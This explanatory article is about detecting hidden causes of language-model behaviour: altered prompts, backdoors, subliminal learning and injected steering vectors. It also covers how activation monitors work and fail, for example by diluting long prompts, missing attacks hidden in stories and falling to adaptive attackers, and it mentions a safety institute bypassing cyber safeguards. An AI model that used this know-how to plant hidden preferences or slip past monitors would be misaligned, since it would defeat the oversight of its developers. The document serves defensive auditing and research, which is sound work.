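### Grok and the altered prompt

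For a few hours on 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, kept bringing up a conspiracy theory about "white genocide" in South Africa. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) gives the example of a baseball podcast that had asked about a player's statistics.

xAI said that somebody had altered the system prompt for Grok's replies on X at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. From its outputs alone, Grok appeared to have a fixation. Although the instruction contained no evidence about baseball, it was part of the input, where users couldn't see it, so the cause wasn't internal.

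Grok's behaviour changed within hours, too quickly for an ordinary round of training, whereas the goblins had increased over several model releases. But we can't tell from a sudden start whether the cause was a new prompt or an injected vector, since Anthropic could have switched on Golden Gate Claude just as suddenly. The developer can find out by running the same questions through the same weights with the earlier system prompt. If the topic disappears, the new prompt was responsible.

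In this case, Grok gave a plausible answer when asked. SpaceDaily reports that it told one user its creators at xAI had instructed it to address the topic. A model can read its system prompt, so this is better evidence than a claim about its own activations. But Grok could have guessed this from the user's question, which asked why it was obsessed. Models also confuse the two causes in the other direction, as the gaslight control showed.

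The public explanation comes from xAI, which said that somebody had circumvented its review process for prompt changes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The Decoder (2025) notes that xAI had given a similar explanation for an incident in February. The company promised a round-the-clock monitoring team and published Grok's system prompts on GitHub. Outsiders can search them for an instruction that would explain a sudden fixation, but this only works if the published prompt is the one in use.

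### "Spiritual bliss" between two Claudes

Some fixations appear only in long conversations. In tests reported in the 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic connected two copies of the model and gave them an open prompt such as "You have complete freedom". In 90% to 100% of the conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness or their own existence. By turn 30, most conversations had moved on to cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji or blank space to represent silence. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor state, meaning that conversations tended to end up there.

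The table shows counts from 200 of these conversations, each 30 turns long.

| Word or symbol | Average uses per conversation | Conversations that contain it | Most uses in one conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| consciousness | 95.7 | 100% | 553 |
| dance | 60.0 | 99% | 531 |
| eternal | 53.8 | 99.5% | 342 |
| Spiral emoji | 15.0 | 16.5% | 2,725 |

The last row shows why an audit should count conversations as well as uses. The 200 conversations averaged 15 spirals each, or about 3,000 in total, but 2,725 of those were in a single conversation. "Eternal", by contrast, recurred in nearly every conversation.

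It is harder to tell how much of this came from the prompt, since two AI models told to talk freely might reasonably start by discussing what they are. Anthropic's audits are better evidence of an internal driver, because the model had specific tasks or roles, some of them harmful, and still reached the same state within 50 turns in about 13% of interactions. In one, it began by planning a criminal network and ended with lines about a "gateless gate".

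Conversation length also mattered. When the two copies could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, usually before the spiritual part. Each reply becomes part of the prompt for the next, so a slight preference for one theme can build up over many turns. By the end, each copy is mostly continuing the text in front of it, so a tester who looked only at the last few turns could reasonably attribute the theme to the input.

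In the 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic compared several models using 200 such conversations for each. Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations but in fewer than 5% of those by Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. The blissful ending appeared in 32% of Opus 4.1's conversations and in none by models from the 4.5 generation onwards.

*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) seems to contradict this. It reports that Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite all reached the bliss state within the first half of the conversation. The results may differ because the two studies defined the state differently. Anthropic counted sequences of affirmations in capitals, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* used a language model to sort conversations into six phases and counted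 the last two, "spiritual/meditative convergence" and "symbolic compression". An exchange of single emoji might fall under symbolic compression, whereas Anthropic put such endings in a separate category.

Newer models have developed other habits. Half of Mythos Preview's conversations centred on uncertainty about its own experience, and 55% ended in circular discussion of why the conversation couldn't end. An audit that counted only the old words and emoji would have found that the problem had almost disappeared. Mythos Preview also brought up the cultural theorist Mark Fisher in several unrelated conversations about philosophy. These mentions are worth counting, but they aren't yet evidence that the model brings him up unusually often, because Anthropic gives no rate and no comparison with other models.

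### Reading a trained-in topic from activation differences

Counting works only if the fixation appears in the sampled outputs. A tester with access to the model before and after fine-tuning can also look for the topic in the activations. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for this, the Activation Difference Lens.

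They ran both versions on 10,000 random web texts and recorded the middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens. For each position j, they averaged the difference over all the texts:

δⱼ = average of (h_after − h_before) at position j

The texts had nothing to do with the fine-tuning, so if a topic appears in δ, the model carries it into unrelated material. The researchers read δ by converting it into the words it most resembled. They also used it as a steering vector, which exaggerated whatever the fine-tuning had added. When they steered a model trained to love cats and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about a "cozy cat coffee".

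The researchers gave these results to a GPT-5 agent and asked it to work out what each of 33 fine-tuned models had learned. Other agents could only chat with the models. A grader scored the answers from 1 to 5, where 2 generally meant the agent had found the broad topic.

| What the agent had | Score of 2 or more | Score of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, no questions to the models | 82% | 24% |
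| Activation differences, 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| No activation differences, 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

These models were unusually easy to read. Most were trained on thousands of documents about a single subject, and the researchers think the trace is a form of overfitting. Adding one ordinary text for every ten training documents weakened it considerably. With equal amounts of each, the agents' average scores no longer rose above 2. The kind of broad training that turns a model into a chat assistant left little or no trace. The goblins came from one reward among many, so this method might well have missed them.

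Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, look at the output scores instead of the activations. At each position in a set of ordinary texts, they list the K tokens whose scores rose most after fine-tuning, then count how often each token makes the list:

s(v) = number of positions where token v is among the K largest increases

This resembles an excess-rate audit, but for words that became more likely, whether or not the model wrote them. A word can go from extremely unlikely to merely unlikely at thousands of positions without appearing in any output. The method found more relevant words than the Activation Difference Lens at every dilution tested, up to two ordinary texts per training document. On models with deliberately planted biases, one pass found words related to more than a third of the biases. The method needs both model versions' scores for the whole vocabulary.

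### A preference in a list of numbers

The model with a preference for cats was trained only on sequences of numbers that never mentioned cats. The agent still identified the preference from the activation differences, without asking the model any questions.

Cloud and colleagues, who made this model, discovered the effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model that it loved a particular animal and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that referred to the animal and fine-tuned a "student" copy of the same original model on the rest. When the teacher had been told it loved owls, students named owls as their favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before fine-tuning.

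*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) found the effect in ordinary prose. A teacher model, GPT-4.1 nano, with a stated preference for an animal, paraphrased sentences on unrelated subjects, and a second model rejected any paraphrase that changed the meaning. Training a student on 10,000 of the accepted paraphrases raised its preference for dolphins by 19.1 points and for eagles by 11.1, compared with training on paraphrases by a teacher with no stated preference. The effects for elephants and wolves were under 3 points, and the effect for owls was not statistically significant.

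They then had the teachers paraphrase hostile sentences, such as one calling dolphins "vicious bullies". The preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points, and the preference for eagles rose by 12.8. Filtering out praise of dolphins would not have helped, because the paraphrases contained none.

OpenAI's filter for creature words removes explicit examples of the habit from its training data, and those examples were common enough to explain much of it. But if a model that favours goblins wrote the remaining text, that text could in principle pass on the preference without containing the filtered words. Nobody has shown that this happened with GPT-5.5.

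### How the preference gets through

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) gives a fairly convincing explanation of subliminal learning. An instruction such as "You love cats" shifts the teacher's activations in a consistent direction, much as a steering vector would. This slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes. The easiest way for the student to imitate those numbers is to learn a similar shift, which also affects its answers about animals.

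Removing the direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers eliminated nearly all of the effect on the student. Resetting the trained student's activations along its own learned direction removed over half of its preference. The explanation also predicts which preferences will transfer. Steering Qwen2.5-7B towards raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs had no effect on its stated favourite, and none of those preferences passed to a student. Different models represent concepts along different directions, which would explain why preferences mostly fail to transfer when teacher and student have different origins.

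Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that subliminal learning is fragile. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them, whose size is set by the rank. In their open-weight models, the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Blank and colleagues also saw subliminal learning only with LoRA.

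The preference also depended heavily on the system prompt. One student model was trained on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, with a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. When asked about favourite animals, the student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers with that prompt, 13.0% with no system prompt, and 0.9% with Qwen's default prompt. To a tester, this preference would look like a backdoor triggered by the system prompt. Anyone auditing a student model should therefore test it with the system prompt used in training as well as a neutral one.

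These results make subliminal learning less of a worry for developers who train all of a model's weights, but it's unclear whether they apply to OpenAI's fine-tuning service, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how the service trains models. The most reliable early demonstrations used that service, as did Gisler and colleagues' experiments. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes that demonstrations usually take tens of thousands of examples, so a few stray outputs from a biased model are unlikely to matter much.

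### Removing a preference that words don't reveal

A preference that doesn't show in the words of the training data might still be detectable from its effect on training. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena et al., 2026) tested methods that estimate how much each piece of training data contributed to a behaviour. For a preference for dogs in Qwen2.5-3B, the 10% of tokens that the best method ranked highest were enough to produce the full effect. The ranking was much less useful for a preference for elephants in the same model. Removing whole examples was less reliable than ignoring individual tokens, and the researchers found no consistent reason for the differences. All these methods require the tester to know which animal to ask about.

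Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, remove that requirement. The suspected teacher writes several datasets for different tasks, and the tester fine-tunes a fresh copy of the original model on each. A hidden preference should change the weights in much the same way every time, while the skills needed for each task should vary. The method, STIFLE, estimates the direction of the preference as

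u ∝ S⁻¹Δ

where Δ is the average change in the weights and S measures how much the changes vary between datasets.

In a simple case, this means dividing each direction's average by its variance. Suppose three datasets change the weights by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 along the preference direction and by 1, 5 and 9 along a skill direction. The skill has the larger average, 5 compared with 1. Dividing by the variances, 0.0067 and 10.7, gives the preference a score of 150 and the skill a score of about 0.5.

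The tester then amplifies the change along this direction and reads what the model writes. In experiments, Qwen2.5-7B began to mention the hidden animal in answers to unrelated questions, which made a hard-to-see preference easy to count. Removing the direction suppressed the preference with almost no loss of task performance.

STIFLE always returns some direction, even if the teacher has no hidden preference, so a person has to judge whether the exaggerated outputs show a fixation or only a shared skill. It can also fail if the preference transfers unevenly between datasets. Egan and colleagues argue that an uneven preference is less dangerous because the student won't show it reliably. They may underestimate the danger, since the wolf preference was almost absent under one system prompt and nearly universal under another.

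## Combining the checks and judging whether a detector works

Several checks together can narrow down a cause that none of them could find alone. In an invented example, a buyer complains that the company's purchasing assistant keeps recommending the same supplier, Norwell. A contractor fine-tuned the assistant from an open-weight model and runs it on its own servers. For each request, the assistant receives quotes from two suppliers, some background documents and a few lines of company data.

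Norwell may offer better terms. If not, a document in the prompt may contain an instruction to favour it, or training may have biased the model towards it. A backdoor could make the model favour Norwell only when some trigger appears, and somebody at the contractor could be injecting a vector. These explanations predict different results for four checks.

| Explanation | Swap the suppliers' names | Keep only the quotes | Give the full prompt to an unrelated model | Run the full prompt on a clean copy of the weights |
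|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better terms | Choice follows the terms | Norwell still wins | Norwell usually wins | Norwell still wins |
| Hidden instruction | Choice follows the name | Preference disappears | Preference usually appears | Preference stays |
| Trained-in bias | Choice follows the name | Preference stays | Preference usually absent | Preference stays |
| Backdoor | Choice follows the name if the trigger is present | Preference disappears if the trigger was in the removed text | Preference absent | Preference stays |
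| Injected vector | Choice follows the name | Preference stays | Preference absent | Preference disappears |

A grounding check isn't in the table because the answers could pass it in all five cases. The assistant can quote every price correctly and still pick the wrong supplier. Asking the assistant takes almost no effort and might reveal a hidden instruction, but a denial would be weak evidence.

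### Narrowing down the cause

The company starts with its existing logs. Norwell won 560 of the last 1,000 requests. Under a simple rule of choosing the cheapest quote that meets the deadline, it would have won 420. The gap of 140 is suspicious but not conclusive, because the rule ignores quality.

Next, the company takes 400 requests and runs each one twice. The second time, it swaps the suppliers' names everywhere, including in email addresses and document titles. In 270 pairs, the assistant chooses the same terms both times. It chooses Norwell both times in 110 pairs and the rival both times in 20. McNemar's statistic for the last two counts is (110 − 20)² / 130 ≈ 62, far larger than chance would likely produce, so better terms can't fully explain the assistant's preference for Norwell.

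The company then repeats the swap with only the quotes in the prompt, and the preference disappears. This suggests that something in the removed text caused it, either an instruction or a trigger. An unrelated model given the full prompt shows no preference for Norwell. This is evidence against an instruction, although the other model may have ignored one.

When the company restores the removed text one piece at a time, the preference returns with the line "Region code: K4". It disappears when the company rewrites the line as "Region: northern Europe". This suggests that the line is a trigger, which often stops working when reworded, rather than an instruction, which should still work.

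So far the company has needed only a few thousand answers, which any customer could generate. A blind search for the trigger could have taken millions. The next check requires the weights, because the contractor's software could be adding a vector only to requests from K4. The company runs the weights on its own computer and the preference is still there, so the cause is in the weights.

Finally, the company examines the fine-tuning data. It includes 900 old orders from region K4, and 850 of them went to Norwell, which once had an exclusive contract there. The model may have learned the link between K4 and Norwell without anybody planting it. But it would behave the same way if somebody had added those orders on purpose, so the company needs records of who chose the data and why to tell the two cases apart.

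With a closed model, the company could not have ruled out that the provider had added a vector to K4 requests. Providers sometimes change a model's behaviour without telling the user. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes a passage from the Claude Fable 5 system card about interventions that limited the model's effectiveness on requests to develop frontier language models. According to *Frontier Model Safety Is Moving to Runtime* (2026), Anthropic did this with altered prompts or steering vectors. Within 36 hours it apologised and switched to a visible method, passing such requests to an older model. Until then, a customer could easily have mistaken the intervention for a lack of ability.

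### The arithmetic of rare cases

The purchasing investigation began with a complaint about a pattern that affected a large share of requests. A monitor that screens every output usually has to detect something much rarer. Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 outputs have an internal driver that makes them harmful. A monitor with 90% recall (the share of driven outputs it catches) and a 1% false positive rate raises 90 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so only about one alarm in 112 is correct.

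A second check on the flagged outputs can help a lot, but how much depends on whether the two checks make the same mistakes.

| Rule for raising an alarm | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check flags the output | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Two checks flag it, with independent errors | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| Two checks flag it, and the second repeats 30% of the first's false alarms | 81 | 3,000 | 2.6% |

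Different detectors tend to make errors on the same unusual inputs, so their errors are seldom independent. For example, an exclusive contract gives the assistant a good reason to recommend one supplier every time. A word count would wrongly flag those answers, and so might a probe trained on examples of favouritism. Detectors that share training data or use the same text are especially likely to fail together.

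Some combinations of detectors work better than others. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared detectors for attempts to get dangerous weapons information out of Claude in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. A linear probe's scores correlated less with those of a separate text classifier than two text classifiers' scores did with each other, although all three detectors were trained on similar data. Averaging the probe with a text classifier also stopped more attacks than either did alone. But the researchers measured the correlation on attempted attacks, so it is better evidence of whether the detectors miss the same attacks than of whether they raise the same false alarms.

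Rerunning the model with altered evidence is often a better second check than another classifier, because it tests the output in a different way. This would take too much compute for a million outputs, but it is feasible for the 10,089 that the monitor flagged. For a suspected backdoor, functional attribution could be the second check instead.

### Five questions about a published detector

A detector with an impressive score may still be useless for finding internal drivers. These questions expose the most common problems.

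1. Does it beat a detector that reads only the text? AttriWiki included this baseline, but many studies don't. The training data can also make a probe's task too easy. With 48 prompts and 4,096 numbers for each, a linear classifier can separate almost any two topics, as *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) points out. That study therefore trained the same kind of probe on irrelevant pairs, such as food and technology, for comparison.

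2. Can it tell an odd input from an altered state? The gaslight control tests this for injected vectors. For a backdoor detector, the equivalent is a set of harmless but unfamiliar requests.

3. Does it find drivers that were absent from its training? One approach is to leave out a whole category. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), which trains probes to detect errors in a model's context, tests them on types of error left out of the training data. Testing only on new examples of familiar types would reward a probe for learning superficial clues, such as the length of a wrong number.

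4. Does changing the signal change the output? A detector that fails this test can still serve as an alarm, but it offers little support for a claim about the cause.

5. How many cases does it catch at a fixed, low false positive rate? The rate has to suit the number of outputs and the number of alarms that people can review.

To answer any of the five questions, researchers must know which test cases are positive. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that, for strategic deception, we don't yet have the necessary examples that we could confidently label as deceptive or honest. Planted backdoors and injected vectors avoid this problem, but individual outputs are much harder to label when a bias or fixation arose by itself.

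The text baseline can change the conclusion of a study. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) compared detectors with and without access to activations, at thresholds meant to allow 5% false alarms. Adding activations to a word-based detector raised the share of high-stakes requests it caught from 38% to 64%. Another test was to predict whether an agent would obey an instruction planted in a tool's output. There, the text-based detector caught two of 38 cases, and adding activations reduced that to one. The baseline in the agent test was stronger because it included predictions by a larger language model.

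A simple internal measure is another useful baseline. Oldfield and colleagues trained monitors to detect when an outside influence had changed a model's answer. In tests on four models, the monitors had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, while using only the gap between the model's scores for its two possible answers gave 0.92 to 0.96.

### Turning a score into an alarm

Gao's agent test shows how far AUROC can mislead. The agent, built on Qwen2.5-7B, had just read a tool result containing a planted instruction. One probe predicted whether the agent would obey the instruction, with an AUROC of 0.92. Gao grouped the agent's ten attempts at each task into one case and set a threshold meant to raise false alarms in at most 5% of cases. At that threshold, the probe caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once.

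AUROC gives equal weight to every pairing of a harmful case with a clean one, but an alarm depends only on the highest scores. A few clean cases with very high scores barely change the AUROC, yet they can force the threshold above the scores of nearly all the harmful cases. The probe raised no false alarms in this test either, so its threshold was probably stricter than necessary.

Other thresholds in the same test were too loose. Two detectors that Gao had set for a 10% false alarm rate had rates of 18.7% and 20.0% on new tasks. Gao calculates that chance alone would produce a rate of 18.7% or higher less than 0.2% of the time, so the new tasks evidently differed from those used to set the thresholds.

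A detector with a higher AUROC can be a worse alarm. When Gao trained a detector of upcoming refusals to concentrate on the highest scores, its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the threshold meant for 10% false alarms it caught 81% of refusals instead of 78%, with fewer false alarms. The same approach failed at the threshold meant for 5%, so it doesn't always help.

Setting a low threshold also takes many clean examples. Suppose a tester collects m independent clean cases and uses their highest score as the threshold. The true false positive rate can exceed α only if none of those cases came from the top α of clean scores, which has probability

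(1 − α)^m

To be 95% confident that the rate is no more than 5%, the tester needs 0.95^m ≤ 0.05, or at least 59 clean cases. A limit of 1% requires 299 cases, and a limit of 0.05% requires 5,990. The tester cannot tell from these numbers how many harmful cases the detector will catch. In a test on a web-browsing agent, Gao had only 23 independent clean cases and could not certify a threshold even for a 10% rate.

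Repeated checks also make false alarms more likely. If a detector has a 5% false positive rate each time it runs, and it runs ten times during one task, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40% if the errors are independent. A developer who interrupts the user at every alarm should therefore report the rate per task. An overall rate can also hide errors that are concentrated in certain cases. In Gao's agent test, the text-based detector raised false alarms in 2.7% of all clean cases but in 14.3% of those involving the messaging service Slack.

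### Activation monitors in commercial models

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have published results for activation monitors on their commercial models. The monitors look for dangerous misuse, such as requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks.

Cunningham and colleagues described Anthropic's design, which uses a probe to screen every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier. The final decision uses both scores. They ran the system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in a shadow deployment, a trial alongside the live service, from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05%, which it would refuse in live use.

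Those 500 include any real attacks, so false alarms made up at most 0.05% of traffic. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with the 0.38% refusal rate reported for an earlier system. But their own comparison gives 0.073% for the previous generation and 0.036% for a version without probes, so most of the benefit is in reduced computation. The new system added 3.5% as much computation as the previous generation did. In about 1,736 hours, people paid to break the new system found one serious weakness and no method that worked on all eight target questions.

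*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) found that probes performed about as well as medium-sized language models used as monitors, with roughly a millionth of the computation. Probes need so little because they reuse activations that the model has to compute anyway.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google (2026) tested what can happen when the inputs change. They trained probes to recognise prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. The probes in the table were trained only on short prompts and conversations, but some test prompts contained whole code repositories as padding. The harmless padded prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens.

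| Detector | False alarms, short coding requests | False alarms, very long requests | Short attacks missed | Very long attacks missed | Attacks hidden in a story missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over all tokens | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 43.4% |
| Google's selected probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% |
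| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% |

The linear probe fails on long prompts because it averages over every token. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, a 100-token attack makes up about 0.01% of the average. The selected probe instead scores ten-token windows and keeps the highest score. However, a longer prompt offers more chances for a harmless window to score highly. One probe that relied on single highest-scoring tokens flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts.

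Training on long prompts also worked but cost 22 times as much. The hidden attacks remained a problem for every detector in the table, and Kramár and colleagues say their methods do little against attackers who adapt. Their best results came from using the probe for clear cases and sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the margins of error were wide. The research informed the probes Google now uses in Gemini, but these error rates come from test sets, not live traffic.

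A small number of labelled examples from the intended setting can help a probe adapt. In a post on the high-stakes probes, the researchers report that adding 32 such examples raised the average AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94.

OpenAI introduced activation classifiers with two of its GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains that when the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check decides whether to continue. The whole monitoring system caught 94.8% of deliberately difficult test cases about biology and 80.6% of those about cybersecurity. OpenAI didn't publish a matching false positive rate, so we can't tell how many harmless conversations the system would interrupt. It did warn in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its extra checks would sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work.

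Test results also don't show how well a monitor will perform against a determined attacker. The UK's AI Security Institute found ways around GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards in every round of testing, often within hours. OpenAI fixed the specific weaknesses it was told about, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

OpenAI trains a separate activation classifier for each model because activation patterns differ between models. Smaller changes may also matter. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) examines how monitors become outdated after an update, including one that only stores the same weights at lower precision. A published error rate therefore applies to one version of a model, and the developer should measure it again after each update.

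### Which internal drivers these monitors cover

These monitors estimate whether a request or answer is dangerous. None is designed to detect any of the five internal drivers. If a backdoor made Claude write instructions for a weapon, Anthropic's probe might well flag them, but it would respond in much the same way if a user had persuaded Claude to write them. A backdoor could also change the activations that the probe reads, and the published tests don't cover that possibility.

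Google's published probes are narrower still because they examine only the prompt. If an injected vector caused a model to add a security hole when answering a harmless coding request, the probes would have nothing to detect.

Developers use internal methods to investigate a model's behaviour, but mostly before release. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic experimented with attribution graphs and sparse autoencoder features as part of its alignment assessment. OpenAI's live monitoring of Astra is closer to the problem because it looks for actions the user didn't authorise, whatever caused them. It checks the model's written reasoning and actions, so it could miss a driver that has no obvious effect on either. For example, the purchasing assistant was authorised to recommend a supplier, so choosing Norwell again would look like ordinary work.
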